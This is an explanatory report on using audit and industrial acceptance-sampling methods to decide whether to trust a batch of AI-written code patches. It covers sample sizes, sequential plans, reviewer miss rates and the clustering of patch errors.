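*Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes how industrial users choose a plan by fixing two points on the curve. The first is an acceptable error rate and the risk of rejecting a batch that has it, called the producer's risk. The second is a rejectable error rate and the risk of accepting a batch that has it, called the consumer's risk, which corresponds to overreliance risk. If the team wants both risks to be at most 5%, with an acceptable rate of 1% and a rejectable rate of 5%, the smallest fixed plan is to review 181 patches and accept the batch if at most four are wrong.

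Auditors instead adjust the sample size to the error rate they expect. For a tolerable rate of 5% at 95% confidence, the AICPA gives 59 items for an expected rate of zero, 93 for 1%, 181 for 2% and 361 for 3%, though it says that samples as large as 361 are included for illustration and may not be worth their cost. Even with these sample sizes, the plan for an expected rate of 1% rejects 24% of batches with exactly that rate, and the plan for 2% rejects 30%. This happens because each plan allows only about as many errors as the auditor expects to find, and a sample will often contain a few more by chance.

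No sampling plan can make a batch with too many faulty patches acceptable. At least 7.8% of the 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified described earlier were faulty. A team reviewing a batch with a 7.8% error rate would have less than a 1% chance of finding 59 correct patches in a row.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Factories have used plans of this kind for about a century. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed some of the first at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s to decide whether to accept a lot (a delivery of manufactured parts). *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, a textbook chapter, lists two families of Dodge–Romig plans. One is based on the lot tolerance percent defective, a defect rate at which the plan has only a small chance, usually 10%, of accepting a lot. This rate works much like a tolerable rate in auditing.

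The other family is based on the average outgoing quality limit, which is the highest average defect rate that can remain after inspection, whatever the quality of the incoming lots. These plans assume that inspectors check every item in each rejected lot and replace the defective ones, so those lots end up nearly perfect. If a team used the plan with 59 reviews on many batches of 2,000 patches, read every rejected batch in full and fixed everything it found, the average error rate after review could not exceed about 0.6%, or 12 wrong patches per batch. This limit is useful to someone who receives patches every week, but any one accepted batch could still contain close to 100 wrong patches.

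The main international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Its plans are based on an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate that the buyer considers satisfactory. Its stated aims include putting "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep the average at or below that limit, and limiting the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot.

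An acceptance quality limit is easy to mistake for a tolerable rate, and a team that does so may accept a batch with too many incorrect patches. MIL-STD-105E, a US military standard with closely related tables, gives a sample of 125 for a lot of 2,000 under normal inspection. With an acceptance quality limit of 4%, the buyer accepts the lot if the sample contains up to ten defective items. A lot that is 5% defective will pass 95% of the time. This suits a buyer who wants to avoid sending back nearly satisfactory deliveries, but it would give almost no protection to a team that wanted to rule out an error rate of 5%.

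Much of the protection in the ISO system comes from its switching rules. When quality falls, the buyer moves to tightened inspection and may stop accepting lots on the basis of samples. When quality stays high, the buyer can take smaller samples, and the 2026 edition adds a procedure for leaving some randomly chosen lots uninspected. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and the switching rules can't help a team with a single batch. A team that receives weekly batches from the same coding agent could reasonably use the standard, but it should probably treat a new version of the model as a new process and start again with normal inspection.

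Some buyers prefer plans that accept a lot only if the sample contains no defects, partly because nobody has to explain accepting a lot with a known fault. This reason is weak for patches, because the team will fix or drop any wrong patch it finds, whatever it decides about the rest. The acceptance number therefore only determines whether the team trusts the patches it hasn't read.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is known

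A team may always stop and reject the batch once the sample can no longer pass. The AICPA has auditors assume that every remaining item is correct, and stop if the result would still be unacceptable. With an acceptance number of zero, the team can stop at the first wrong patch. This doesn't change the overreliance risk, because the team would have rejected the batch anyway.

The rule saves the most time on the worst batches. If 10% of the patches are wrong, the team will read about 10 on average before rejecting the batch or finishing the sample. If 5% are wrong, it will read about 19.

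However, a sample that stops at the first wrong patch no longer gives a fair estimate of the error rate. If the first wrong patch is the fifth one read, the sample rate is 20%, but only because the team stopped there. When the true rate is 5%, these sample rates average about 16%. The GAO therefore suggests that auditors consider finishing a failed sample if they need to estimate the deviation rate, for example to judge how serious a weakness is.

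Discovery sampling is the AICPA's name for a plan that assumes no deviations. Auditors use it when a single deviation would matter, as with fraud. The auditor chooses a deviation rate and takes a sample large enough that it would probably contain at least one deviation if the true rate were that high. For example, if 20 of a team's 2,000 patches deleted customer data, a sample of 277 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the team found one, it would stop sampling and look for the cause.

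### Why a failed sample can't simply be extended

Suppose the team finds one wrong patch among its 59. Reviewing 34 more and accepting the batch if they are all correct would give a bad batch two chances to pass, even though the table of fixed plans allows one wrong patch in 93.

If 5% of the patches are wrong, the chance that the first 59 are all correct is 4.85%. The chance that exactly one of them is wrong is 15.06%, and the chance that the next 34 are all correct is 17.48%. The overreliance risk is therefore

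4.85% + 15.06% × 17.48% = 7.5%.

Each further extension raises the risk. If the team is also willing to accept two wrong patches in 124, the risk rises to 9.3%. Adding three in 153 raises it to 10.6%, and adding four in 181 raises it to 11.7%, more than twice what the team intended. Each row of the table is correct only if the team chose it beforehand, rather than trying the rows in turn.

Two of the six audit firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues allow something similar. Their auditors may double a sample that contained deviations and accept the control if they find no more. With a sample of 22 and a tolerable rate of 10%, this option raises the overreliance risk from 9.8% to 12.2% if auditors may use it only after a single deviation, and to 18.7% if they may use it after any number. An expert at another firm said the firm typically doesn't extend samples because its auditors would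 probably keep finding deviations.

The GAO generally considers it inappropriate to extend a sample unless the auditor planned for this in advance. It tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist first and not to use its tables to evaluate the result. If an auditor extended a sample from 45 items with no deviations to 78 with one, the risk would be 14.3% instead of 10%.

### Plans with more than one stage

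The team can review a second sample after finding an error if it plans for this from the start. It could review 68 patches, accept the batch if all of them are correct and reject it if two or more are wrong. If exactly one is wrong, it would review another 34 and accept the batch only if they are all correct. The overreliance risk is just under 5%, because the larger first sample offsets the risk added by the second. If 1% of the batch is wrong, the team will accept it 75% of the time, after about 80 reviews on average. The fixed plan with 93 reviews accepts it 76% of the time, so the two-stage plan does nearly as well with fewer reviews.

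Auditors call this sequential or stop-or-go sampling. The AICPA describes a plan with up to four stages, for a tolerable rate of 5% and an overreliance risk of 10%.

| Items examined so far | Rely on the control if deviations so far are | Examine more if they are | Reduce reliance if they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| 101 | 1 or fewer | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 152 | 2 or fewer | 3 | 4 |
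| 203 | 3 or fewer | – | 4 |

The binomial formula gives an overreliance risk of 9.8% for the whole plan, which is within the plan's stated limit. The AICPA calculates that when the true deviation rate is 0.5%, an auditor will examine 65 items on average, compared with 77 for the fixed plan. The saving depends on a low deviation rate, and when the true rate is 5%, an auditor who finishes each stage will examine about 95. Some auditors stop if they have found two or three deviations by the second stage, since they might have to examine another 102 items. Stopping then doesn't increase the overreliance risk, because it can only lead to more rejections.

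Abraham Wald extended the idea during the Second World War with a test that allows a decision after every item. The inspector divides the probability of the results so far under an acceptable error rate by their probability under a rejectable one. With rates of 1% and 5%, each correct patch multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each wrong patch divides it by 5. If the team wants both risks to be about 5%, it accepts the batch when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

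The team will accept the batch after 72 reviews if it has found no wrong patches, or after 112 if it has found one. It will reject the batch if it finds two wrong patches in the first eight reviews or three in the first 48. By Wald's approximation, it will need about 107 reviews on average if 1% of the patches are wrong and about 64 if 5% are wrong. The smallest fixed-size plan with the same two risks needs 181. But the team can't know beforehand how long the review will take. A batch with an error rate of 2.5% takes about 130 reviews on average and could take far more.

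### Looking after every review

Wald's test ends in a yes or a no. A team may also want to know the upper limit at any point in the review, and to stop whenever it likes. A confidence sequence allows this because it is a series of limits, one for each sample size, built so that there is at least a 95% chance that all of them are correct. The ordinary limit's 95% applies only to a single calculation at a sample size chosen in advance. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967.

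One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a bettor who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is 1%, against a bookmaker who sets the odds as if it were 5%. Each correct patch multiplies the bettor's money by 0.99/0.95, and each wrong one divides it by 5, as in Wald's ratio. The bet is fair if the true rate is 5% and favors the bookmaker if it is higher. In either case, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $20 is at most one in twenty. So a team that accepts the batch only when the money reaches $20 has an overreliance risk of at most 5%, no matter how often it checks the total.

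| Wrong patches found | Reviews needed with a fixed plan | Reviews needed when looking after every one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

To turn this into an upper limit, the bettor makes a separate bet against every possible error rate. The limit is the highest rate whose bet hasn't yet reached $20. If all n patches reviewed are correct, the limit is 1 − 0.99 × 0.05^(1/n). For n = 60, that is 5.8%, compared with the ordinary limit of 4.9%.

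The team has to choose the 1% before the review. If it expects an error rate nearer 2%, it can have the bettor bet on 2% instead. It will then need 97 clean reviews, but each wrong patch will add only about 30 more instead of 40. The simple version assumes that the odds stay the same from one draw to the next, which is nearly true for a hundred or so draws from 2,000 patches. Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas published exact versions for finite lists in 2020.

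For a single batch and one reviewer, a fixed or two-stage plan is probably easier to follow and explain. A confidence sequence is more useful if several people will watch the results as they come in, or if time could run out at any point.

### Drawing the sample

All of these plans assume a random sample, and small departures from randomness can do more harm than a poor choice of plan. Once the team has finalized a list that identifies the exact version of each patch, a computer can shuffle it using a recorded starting number (a seed), so that anyone can reproduce the order. The first 59 patches in the shuffled list are the sample, and the rest are available for later stages or to replace void entries. The AICPA requires auditors to use spare items in the order their random numbers were drawn.

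If a plan allows early acceptance, the reviewer also has to read the patches in that order. A reviewer who starts with the short, simple patches might find 73 correct ones and stop before reading any difficult ones.

Choosing patches by hand isn't good enough, even if the reviewer tries to be fair. Christensen and colleagues note some evidence that auditors struggle to avoid bias without a random sample, and that one is easy to draw in a spreadsheet. Five of the six firms they surveyed permit haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of those five mentioned requiring a larger sample to compensate. Reading every patch from a few chosen days is no better. If an auditor examines all the vouchers from three days of the year, the AICPA counts this as a sample of three items, however many vouchers there are.

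The most tempting mistake is to replace a patch because it is hard to review. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 patches are long and complicated, and a quarter of them are wrong, while only 2% of the other 1,700 are. The batch then contains 109 wrong patches, or about 5.5%. If the reviewer keeps every patch drawn, a random sample of 59 has less than a 4% chance of containing no wrong patches. If the reviewer swaps every complicated patch for a simpler one, that chance rises to about 30%.

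A patch that nobody can judge stays in the sample and counts as a deviation. The GAO lets auditors leave an item unexamined if counting it as a deviation wouldn't change the conclusion. With a plan of 93 reviews and an acceptance number of one, the team could therefore leave one such patch unjudged and still accept the batch, as long as the other 92 are correct.

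## What counts as a wrong patch, and how far can the reviewer be trusted?

The upper limits in the last two sections assume that every verdict on a sampled patch is right. Reviewers miss defects, and each miss makes the batch look better than it is. If a reviewer catches only 60% of wrong patches and finds none in a sample of 59 patches, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 8.3%, not 5.0%. A team can't measure what share of wrong patches its reviewer catches until it has decided what makes a patch wrong.

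### Errors that a larger sample can't fix

Auditors call this problem nonsampling risk, which the PCAOB defines as all audit risk that doesn't come from sampling. An auditor may choose a test that can't reveal the error, or may read a document and fail to recognize the misstatement. Examining every item wouldn't help in either case. If 100 of the 2,000 patches are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer will still miss about 40 after reading the whole batch.

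The definition is in paragraph .11 of AS 2315, and an amendment to that paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year* lists the amendment among those that accompany QC 1000, a new standard on audit firms' quality control. The current paragraph ends with a reference to a standard on the older quality control rules, so the amendment probably updates that reference without changing the definition.

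According to the same paragraph, good planning, supervision and firm management can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. That is plausible for invoice approvals, where a signature is either present or absent, but much less so for code. Kwon (2026) is more cautious in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. An AI code-review system made no errors in 178 claims, which would ordinarily put the error rate below about 2%, but Kwon declines to cite that figure as an upper bound because it assumes independent trials and a complete check of the claims.

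### Four standards for a correct patch

Suppose a model fixes the calendar program from earlier, which crashes on 29 February 2024, by treating every year divisible by four as a leap year, while the project's developer used the full rule, under which 2100 is not a leap year. Whether the model's patch is correct depends on the standard used to judge it.

| Standard | Verdict on the model's patch |
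|---|---|
| It passes a wider set of tests | Correct, unless a test happens to use a year like 2100 |
| It behaves like the developer's fix | Wrong, because the two programs differ in 2100 |
| It meets the stated requirement | Correct, if the calendar only has to handle dates up to 2050 |
| A maintainer would merge it | Possibly not, if the project already has a date library that does this |

Wider tests are easy to run and give the same result whoever runs them, but they still leave some behavior untested, and the software that runs them can be faulty. Wu and colleagues describe an early audit of repair tools in which the patched program, a PHP interpreter, was itself used in checking its test results.

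Comparing a patch with the developer's fix catches more wrong patches, but it can also reject correct ones. In a study cited by Wu and colleagues, 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developer's version. Even a difference in behavior is an error only if the program has to handle the input that causes it and the requirement specifies the output. The PatchDiff study, covered in a later section, therefore kept a category for uncertain verdicts. New work often has no developer's fix to compare with.

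The merge standard is usually the strictest. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google, 2025) counts a patch as valid if it fixes the underlying bug and would pass human code review. Its automated judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the test for the reported bug. In 61% of those rejections, the patch broke a specific requirement, sometimes one about coding style, but may still have fixed the bug. A study by the evaluation group METR, also covered later, found that maintainers don't always accept human-written patches either.

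Whether a patch was merged is also a separate question from whether a reviewer would merge it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in the AIDev dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. A merge is therefore weak evidence that a person judged the code.

The stated requirement is probably the best standard for estimating how many patches are correct. The reviewer can use tests and any developer's fix as aids. A team that also cares about style can count "correct, but we wouldn't merge it" separately in the same sample.

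### Why the rule has to come before the review

Reviewers disagree a lot when each applies their own idea of correctness. Shi and colleagues had three engineers each write their own list of requirements for five bugs, then judge 52 patches for those bugs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The engineers disagreed about root causes, unnecessary changes and non-functional requirements, and they sometimes misread the code.

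Much of the disagreement came from differences between the engineers' lists. When the same engineer judged the patches again using a colleague's list, their two sets of verdicts agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.49. When two engineers used the same list, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. The three engineers then wrote a shared list for each bug, and three new reviewers using those lists reached a kappa of 0.66.

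A team with an acceptance number of zero has a further reason to write the rule first. Suppose the reviewer has found 58 correct patches and one doubtful one. If the reviewer calls the doubtful patch wrong, someone has to read the other 1,941 patches, so it would be easy to decide that it is good enough. If 5% of the batch is wrong and the reviewer excuses half of the wrong patches this way, the chance of accepting the batch rises from 4.8% to 22%.

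A reviewer can notice a defect and still accept the patch. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a test of automated reviewers, one reviewer accepted 28 wrong patches although 16 of its reviews named the defect. Human reviewers could do the same if nobody has told them which defects make a patch wrong.

The Google template is a reasonable model for the rule. It records the root cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. A language model wrote the first drafts, and engineers had to edit 44 of 50. They mostly deleted nonessential requirements, and in ten drafts they loosened requirements that only the developer's own fix would have met. For a batch of different tasks, the team needs one general rule and a short list for each sampled task. It should write each list before the reviewer sees the patch, and say whether unnecessary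 changes count as deviations.

### How often reviewers disagree or miss a defect

*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of human verdicts on patches. It predates coding agents, and its patches came from eight older repair tools that searched for or computed small edits. One of the tools could only delete code. Thirty-five professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. They saw the original developer's fix next to the tool's patch and said whether the two were equivalent, or could answer "I don't know".

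All five reviewers gave the same answer for 118 patches, or 62%. A majority agreed on 187, calling 152 wrong and 35 correct. Researchers who had built repair tools had earlier labeled the same patches and called ten of the 152 correct. Two programs that generate tests from the developer's fix together exposed only 51 of the 152.

Some of the disagreement was due to carelessness. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had voted against a majority to look again, without telling them why. Of the eight who replied, five changed their answer to match the majority. The developers had agreed to spend up to an hour each, or little more than two minutes per verdict.

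Other work from that period also found errors in manual labels. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) started with 185 patches that the makers of repair tools had labeled correct, and kept 177 after checking them. Three students judged each of 174 patches and were unanimous on 88%, but because nearly all of those patches were correct, this agreement doesn't show that reviewers would notice a wrong one.

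Shi and colleagues provide newer evidence from 115 patches that Google's repair agent wrote for 48 bugs. Three engineers judged each patch using the same requirements. They all agreed on 81 patches (70%) and settled the other 34 by discussion. In 15 of the 34, someone had overlooked a written requirement, and only two disputes were about whether the code worked.

These counts also give a rough miss rate. The engineers finally agreed that 71 patches were invalid, and they had been unanimous about 46 of them. One or two of the three engineers must have initially accepted each of the other 25, which makes 25 to 50 wrong acceptances in 213 verdicts. An engineer working alone therefore caught between 77% and 88% of the invalid patches. By the same reasoning, an engineer rejected between 7% and 14% of the valid ones. The true miss rate could be higher, since the count leaves out any defect that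 all three missed. The engineers also had better guidance than most reviewers, and they had good reason to stay alert because more than half of the patches were invalid.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have directly measured what share of wrong AI-written patches professional reviewers miss in ordinary work. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, software engineers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model but didn't review it more thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations and found that human reviewers now leave fewer comments per thousand lines, which suggests they are paying less attention. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points to research on automation in other fields,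 where people tend to accept a machine's wrong suggestions and overlook what it left out. A written list of what the patch should contain makes an omission, such as a missing error handler, easier to notice.

### Correcting the limit for missed defects

Suppose first that the reviewer never rejects a correct patch. If a share p of the batch is wrong and the reviewer catches a share s of wrong patches, the reviewer will reject a share s × p of the batch. The sample puts an upper limit on s × p, and dividing that limit by s gives the limit on p. If the reviewer rejects none of 59 sampled patches and s = 0.6, the limit on p is 4.95% / 0.6, or 8.3%.

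| Share of wrong patches caught | Upper limit after 59 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a 5% limit | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% wrong after 59 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 59 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 66 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 74 | 9.0% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 99 | 17% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 119 | 22% |

The same division works if the reviewer finds some wrong patches. If the reviewer finds one in a sample of 60, the apparent limit is 7.7%, which becomes 12.8% if s is 0.6.

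The right s is the reviewer's chance of catching a wrong patch, averaged over the wrong patches in this batch. If a reviewer always notices crashes but rarely notices security holes, s is lower when more of the wrong patches have security holes instead of crashes. A value of s measured on another project, or even on another model's patches, may not apply.

### Correcting for errors in both directions

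A reviewer may also reject correct patches. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call s the test's sensitivity. Its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, or here the share of correct patches that the reviewer accepts. Let f be the share of correct patches that the reviewer wrongly rejects, which is one minus the specificity. The share of patches that the reviewer rejects, a, is then

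a = s · p + f · (1 − p).

Subtracting f from both sides gives a − f = (s − f) · p, and therefore

p = (a − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. The algebra is the same for a human reviewer.

Suppose a reviewer rejects six of 60 patches, so a is 10%. If s is 80% and f is 5%, the corrected error rate is (10% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or about 6.7%. In a batch of 2,000, that is about 133 wrong patches, whereas the uncorrected rate would give 200. Nearly half of the rejections would be mistakes, because correct patches far outnumber wrong ones.

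With samples this small, the estimate is very unstable, because each additional rejection raises it by 2.2 percentage points. It is exactly zero with three rejections and −2.2% with two. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula turns negative whenever the apparent rate is below the false-positive rate. Researchers usually replace a negative result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but this can make a batch appear to have no wrong patches even though the sample contained rejected ones.

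The team also has to estimate s and f from a second sample of patches it already knows to be correct or wrong. Say the reviewer caught 16 of the 20 wrong patches and rejected one of the 20 correct ones, which makes f 5% and the corrected error rate 6.7%. A different verdict on a single correct patch would change that rate a lot. If the reviewer had rejected two correct patches, f would be 10% and the corrected error rate would be zero. If the reviewer had rejected none, the corrected error rate would be 12.5%.

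Lee and colleagues give an interval formula that allows for chance in both samples. In this example, the formula gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 19%, compared with 18.8% for six rejections in 60 without correction. The correction therefore lowers the best estimate by a third but does not lower the upper limit.

Reviewing more patches from the batch can't remove the uncertainty about s and f. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) points out that the interval's width never shrinks to zero as the main sample grows, and that specificity must be measured especially carefully when the disease is rare. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) adds a term for misclassification to the variance when the sample comes from a fixed list, such as a batch of patches.

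The correction also becomes less reliable as s and f get closer. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) explains that the variance is proportional to 1/(s − f)², so halving the gap doubles the standard error. When the gap is small, the corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge on one model's output and applying the result to another's. On biology questions, one automated judge had a gap of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's.

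A team reviewing a few dozen patches would do better to make f small enough to ignore. It can do this by requiring evidence for each rejection, such as an input that produces the wrong output, and having a second person confirm it. This adds little work, because a batch worth accepting produces few rejections. The team then only needs to divide the apparent limit by s. But s has to cover the whole procedure, including any real defects that the second person wrongly dismisses.

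### Measuring what the reviewer misses

The most direct way to estimate s is to plant defects. Someone other than the reviewer mixes patches known to be wrong into the sample, and the team counts how many the reviewer catches. The planted patches have to pass the project's tests, because every patch in the batch does. The team has to leave them out of the batch's error rate and make sure nobody merges them.

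The number of planted patches limits how precisely the team can estimate s. The last column of the table allows a 2.5% chance of error in the limit on s and another 2.5% in the limit on the rejection rate, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence.

| Planted patches caught | Estimated s | Limit after 59 clean reviews, taking the estimate as exact | Limit allowing for chance in both samples |
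|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| 32 of 40 | 80% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Preparing 20 planted patches takes time, and reviewing them at half an hour each adds ten hours to a review that takes about 30. That is a lot of extra work for a higher limit, but the limit of 5.0% was valid only for a perfect reviewer.

Planted defects may also be easier to handle than real ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 programming students working with AI-written code. Some bugs arose naturally from the students' prompts, and the researchers' software inserted others into working code. Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt when the bug had been inserted. They could see which tests had failed, so the study measured repair rather than detection, but reviewers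 might well show the same pattern. The choice of planted defects also affects how many are caught. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), automated reviewers caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of planted bugs, depending partly on how much a reviewer had to know about fields such as insurance or aviation.

The best defective patches to plant are probably the model's own mistakes from earlier batches, such as patches that passed their tests and later caused a failure. Even these leave out the mistakes nobody has found. A reviewer who knows about the planting may read more carefully than usual, and in that case the team should plant defects in every review.

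Another way to estimate s is to have two people review the same patches. If the second reviewer finds four wrong patches and the first reviewer independently found two of those four, the first reviewer's s is about 50%. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method needs enough wrong patches to compare, but a sample of 59 will contain only about three if 5% of the batch is wrong. It also assumes that the reviewers miss different things. If both overlook the same subtle defects, each will seem to catch a larger share of the wrong patches than they really do.

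Adjudication, in which the reviewers discuss their disagreements or a third person decides, improves the verdicts but also misses wrong patches that both reviewers accepted, because nobody discusses those. It can also take time, as Shi and colleagues' engineers had to discuss 30% of their patches, even with shared requirements.

Double review also takes more hours than single review to reach the same limit. If each reviewer catches 60% of wrong patches independently, two together catch 84%, and the team needs 70 clean patches for a limit of 5%, which takes 70 hours of reading. A single reviewer who catches 60% would need 99 clean patches but only about 50 hours, because reading a new patch can reveal more than rechecking an old one.

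## Do a model's patch errors cluster by type of code?

Errors cluster strongly among patches for the same task. They cluster only weakly by repository, at least on the one benchmark where this has been measured well. They probably also cluster by type of code, such as the programming language or the kind of vulnerability, but the studies that suggest this cover too few separate tasks of each type to show how strongly. Most of these studies count patches that failed a benchmark's tests, whereas a team reviewing a batch is worried about wrong patches that passed.

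### How to measure clustering

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. If a share p of all patches is wrong, the total variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). If the groups' own error rates vary around p with variance σ², then

ρ = σ² / (p(1 − p)).

ρ is zero if every group has the same error rate, and one if each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. It also shows how much one wrong patch reveals about its neighbors. If a reviewer finds a wrong patch, the chance that another patch from the same group is wrong is p + ρ(1 − p). In a batch with an error rate of 5%, that chance is 8.2% if ρ is 0.034, and 75% if ρ is 0.74.

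When errors are rare, ρ can be low even if error rates differ greatly between types of code. Suppose a batch is split equally between two languages, and 10% of the patches in one are wrong but none in the other. Then p is 5%, σ² is 0.0025, and ρ is 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.05, even though every error is in the same language.

### Patches for the same task

The best evidence about wrong patches that pass their tests comes from Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team took 63 crashes from the final of a DARPA security contest and gave each one to ten combinations of four agent programs and five models that were current in February 2026. Each agent had up to three attempts to write a patch that compiled, passed the project's existing tests and stopped the crash. The team then reviewed all 630 patches by hand and found 145 that had passed every automated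 check but were wrong.

Those 145 patches, 23% of the total, belonged to only 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, an average of more than four each. If every patch had independently had a 23% chance of being wrong in this way, the probability that a vulnerability had no such patches in any of the ten setups would have been 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. About 58 vulnerabilities, rather than 34, would then have had at least one.

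Team Atlanta's post doesn't give the number for each vulnerability, but the totals limit what ρ can be. If the 145 patches were spread as evenly as possible over the 34 vulnerabilities, with four or five each, ρ would be about 0.18. If they were as concentrated as possible, with all ten patches wrong for 12 of the vulnerabilities, ρ would be about 0.79.

The automated checks can't explain much of this pattern, although a vulnerability would have no wrong patches among the 145 if no agent got a patch past them. The approximate success rates in the post imply that the best and weakest setups each got between 56 and 60 patches through. Even if every agent had failed the checks on the same seven vulnerabilities, independent errors would have left about 53 of the remaining 56 with at least one wrong patch.

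A more serious limitation is that each of the five models appears twice among the ten setups, once in its maker's own agent program and once in GitHub's Copilot. The setups therefore aren't independent, and some of the clustering may come from the same model making the same errors in both programs. Each setup also ran only once, and the contest's organizers had created the vulnerabilities artificially.

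Different agents did make some of the same mistakes. In a challenge based on the network analyzer Wireshark, many agents relied on a packet length that an attacker could set. In one based on the logging library Log4j, many restricted a dangerous feature to certain protocols when the correct fix was to disable it. But some agents must have succeeded where others failed, because when Team Atlanta had a model choose among several agents' patches for the same vulnerability, the accuracy of the chosen patches nearly always matched or exceeded that of the best single agent.

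When one model attempts the same task repeatedly, its results cluster very strongly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, ran three models three times each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed the benchmark's tests in 70 of its 300 attempts. If those failures had been independent, about 54 tasks would have had both passing and failing runs, but only 16 did. The published counts give a ρ of about 0.70 for Claude, 0.78 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Gemini 3 Pro. One task required adding a parameter to the database code of Django, a web framework. The models updated the main module but kept missing a related class in a separate PostgreSQL folder.

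A study can therefore include thousands of patches and still provide little evidence about code in general. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) analyzed 6,080 patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for just six vulnerabilities. Of these patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without harming anything else. The company's summary says this rate "varied considerably" between vulnerabilities but doesn't give the six rates. Each vulnerability was also in a different codebase, so even with those rates, readers couldn't separate the effect of the task from that of the repository or the kind of vulnerability.

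flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, cites a more specific result from the full paper. Of 783 patches for a Linux vulnerability called Copy Fail, 248 (32%) contained the same off-by-one error, a mistake in which a program counts one too many or one too few. The two models made it at almost the same rate, 32% for ChatGPT and 31% for Claude, and the Linux maintainers had made it in their own first fix. According to the post, the automated grader caught only 24 of the 248, and its grades agreed with human review just 65.9% of the time. If that is right, the 26.0% is itself uncertain. The count of 248 is more reliable, because it came from comparing each patch with the corrected fix, without the grader.

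In the same study, errors also clustered by prompt. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports fix rates of 65.0% when models received correct guidance, 50.4% with no guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. These rates appear to include patches that fixed the vulnerability but changed other behavior. If a team uses one set of instructions for a whole batch, a mistake in those instructions could affect patches for otherwise unrelated tasks.

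### Tasks made from the same template

A model that can solve one task can usually solve nearly identical ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school math problems built from templates. Problems from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. For a small math model with 1.5 billion parameters, ρ between such problems was about 0.74.

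The closest equivalent in programming is probably a batch in which a model makes the same change in many places, such as replacing an outdated library call in 200 files. If the model misunderstands the new library, it may well make the same mistake in most of them. There appears to be no published measurement of ρ for such batches. The math figure is only a loose guide because Qiu scored each problem by the average of 16 attempts, while a batch usually contains one attempt at each change. Averaging removes much of the luck in a single attempt and so raises ρ.

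### Patches for the same repository

Qiu also measured clustering by repository, using public results for 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Each system had attempted the same 500 tasks once, and the tasks came from 12 Python repositories. The median ρ was only 0.034, and the middle 90% of systems had values between 0.007 and 0.073.

For a system that solves 70% of the tasks, a ρ of 0.034 means that its success rate varies across repositories with a standard deviation of about 8.5 percentage points. This is noticeable, but most of the variation is between tasks in the same repository.

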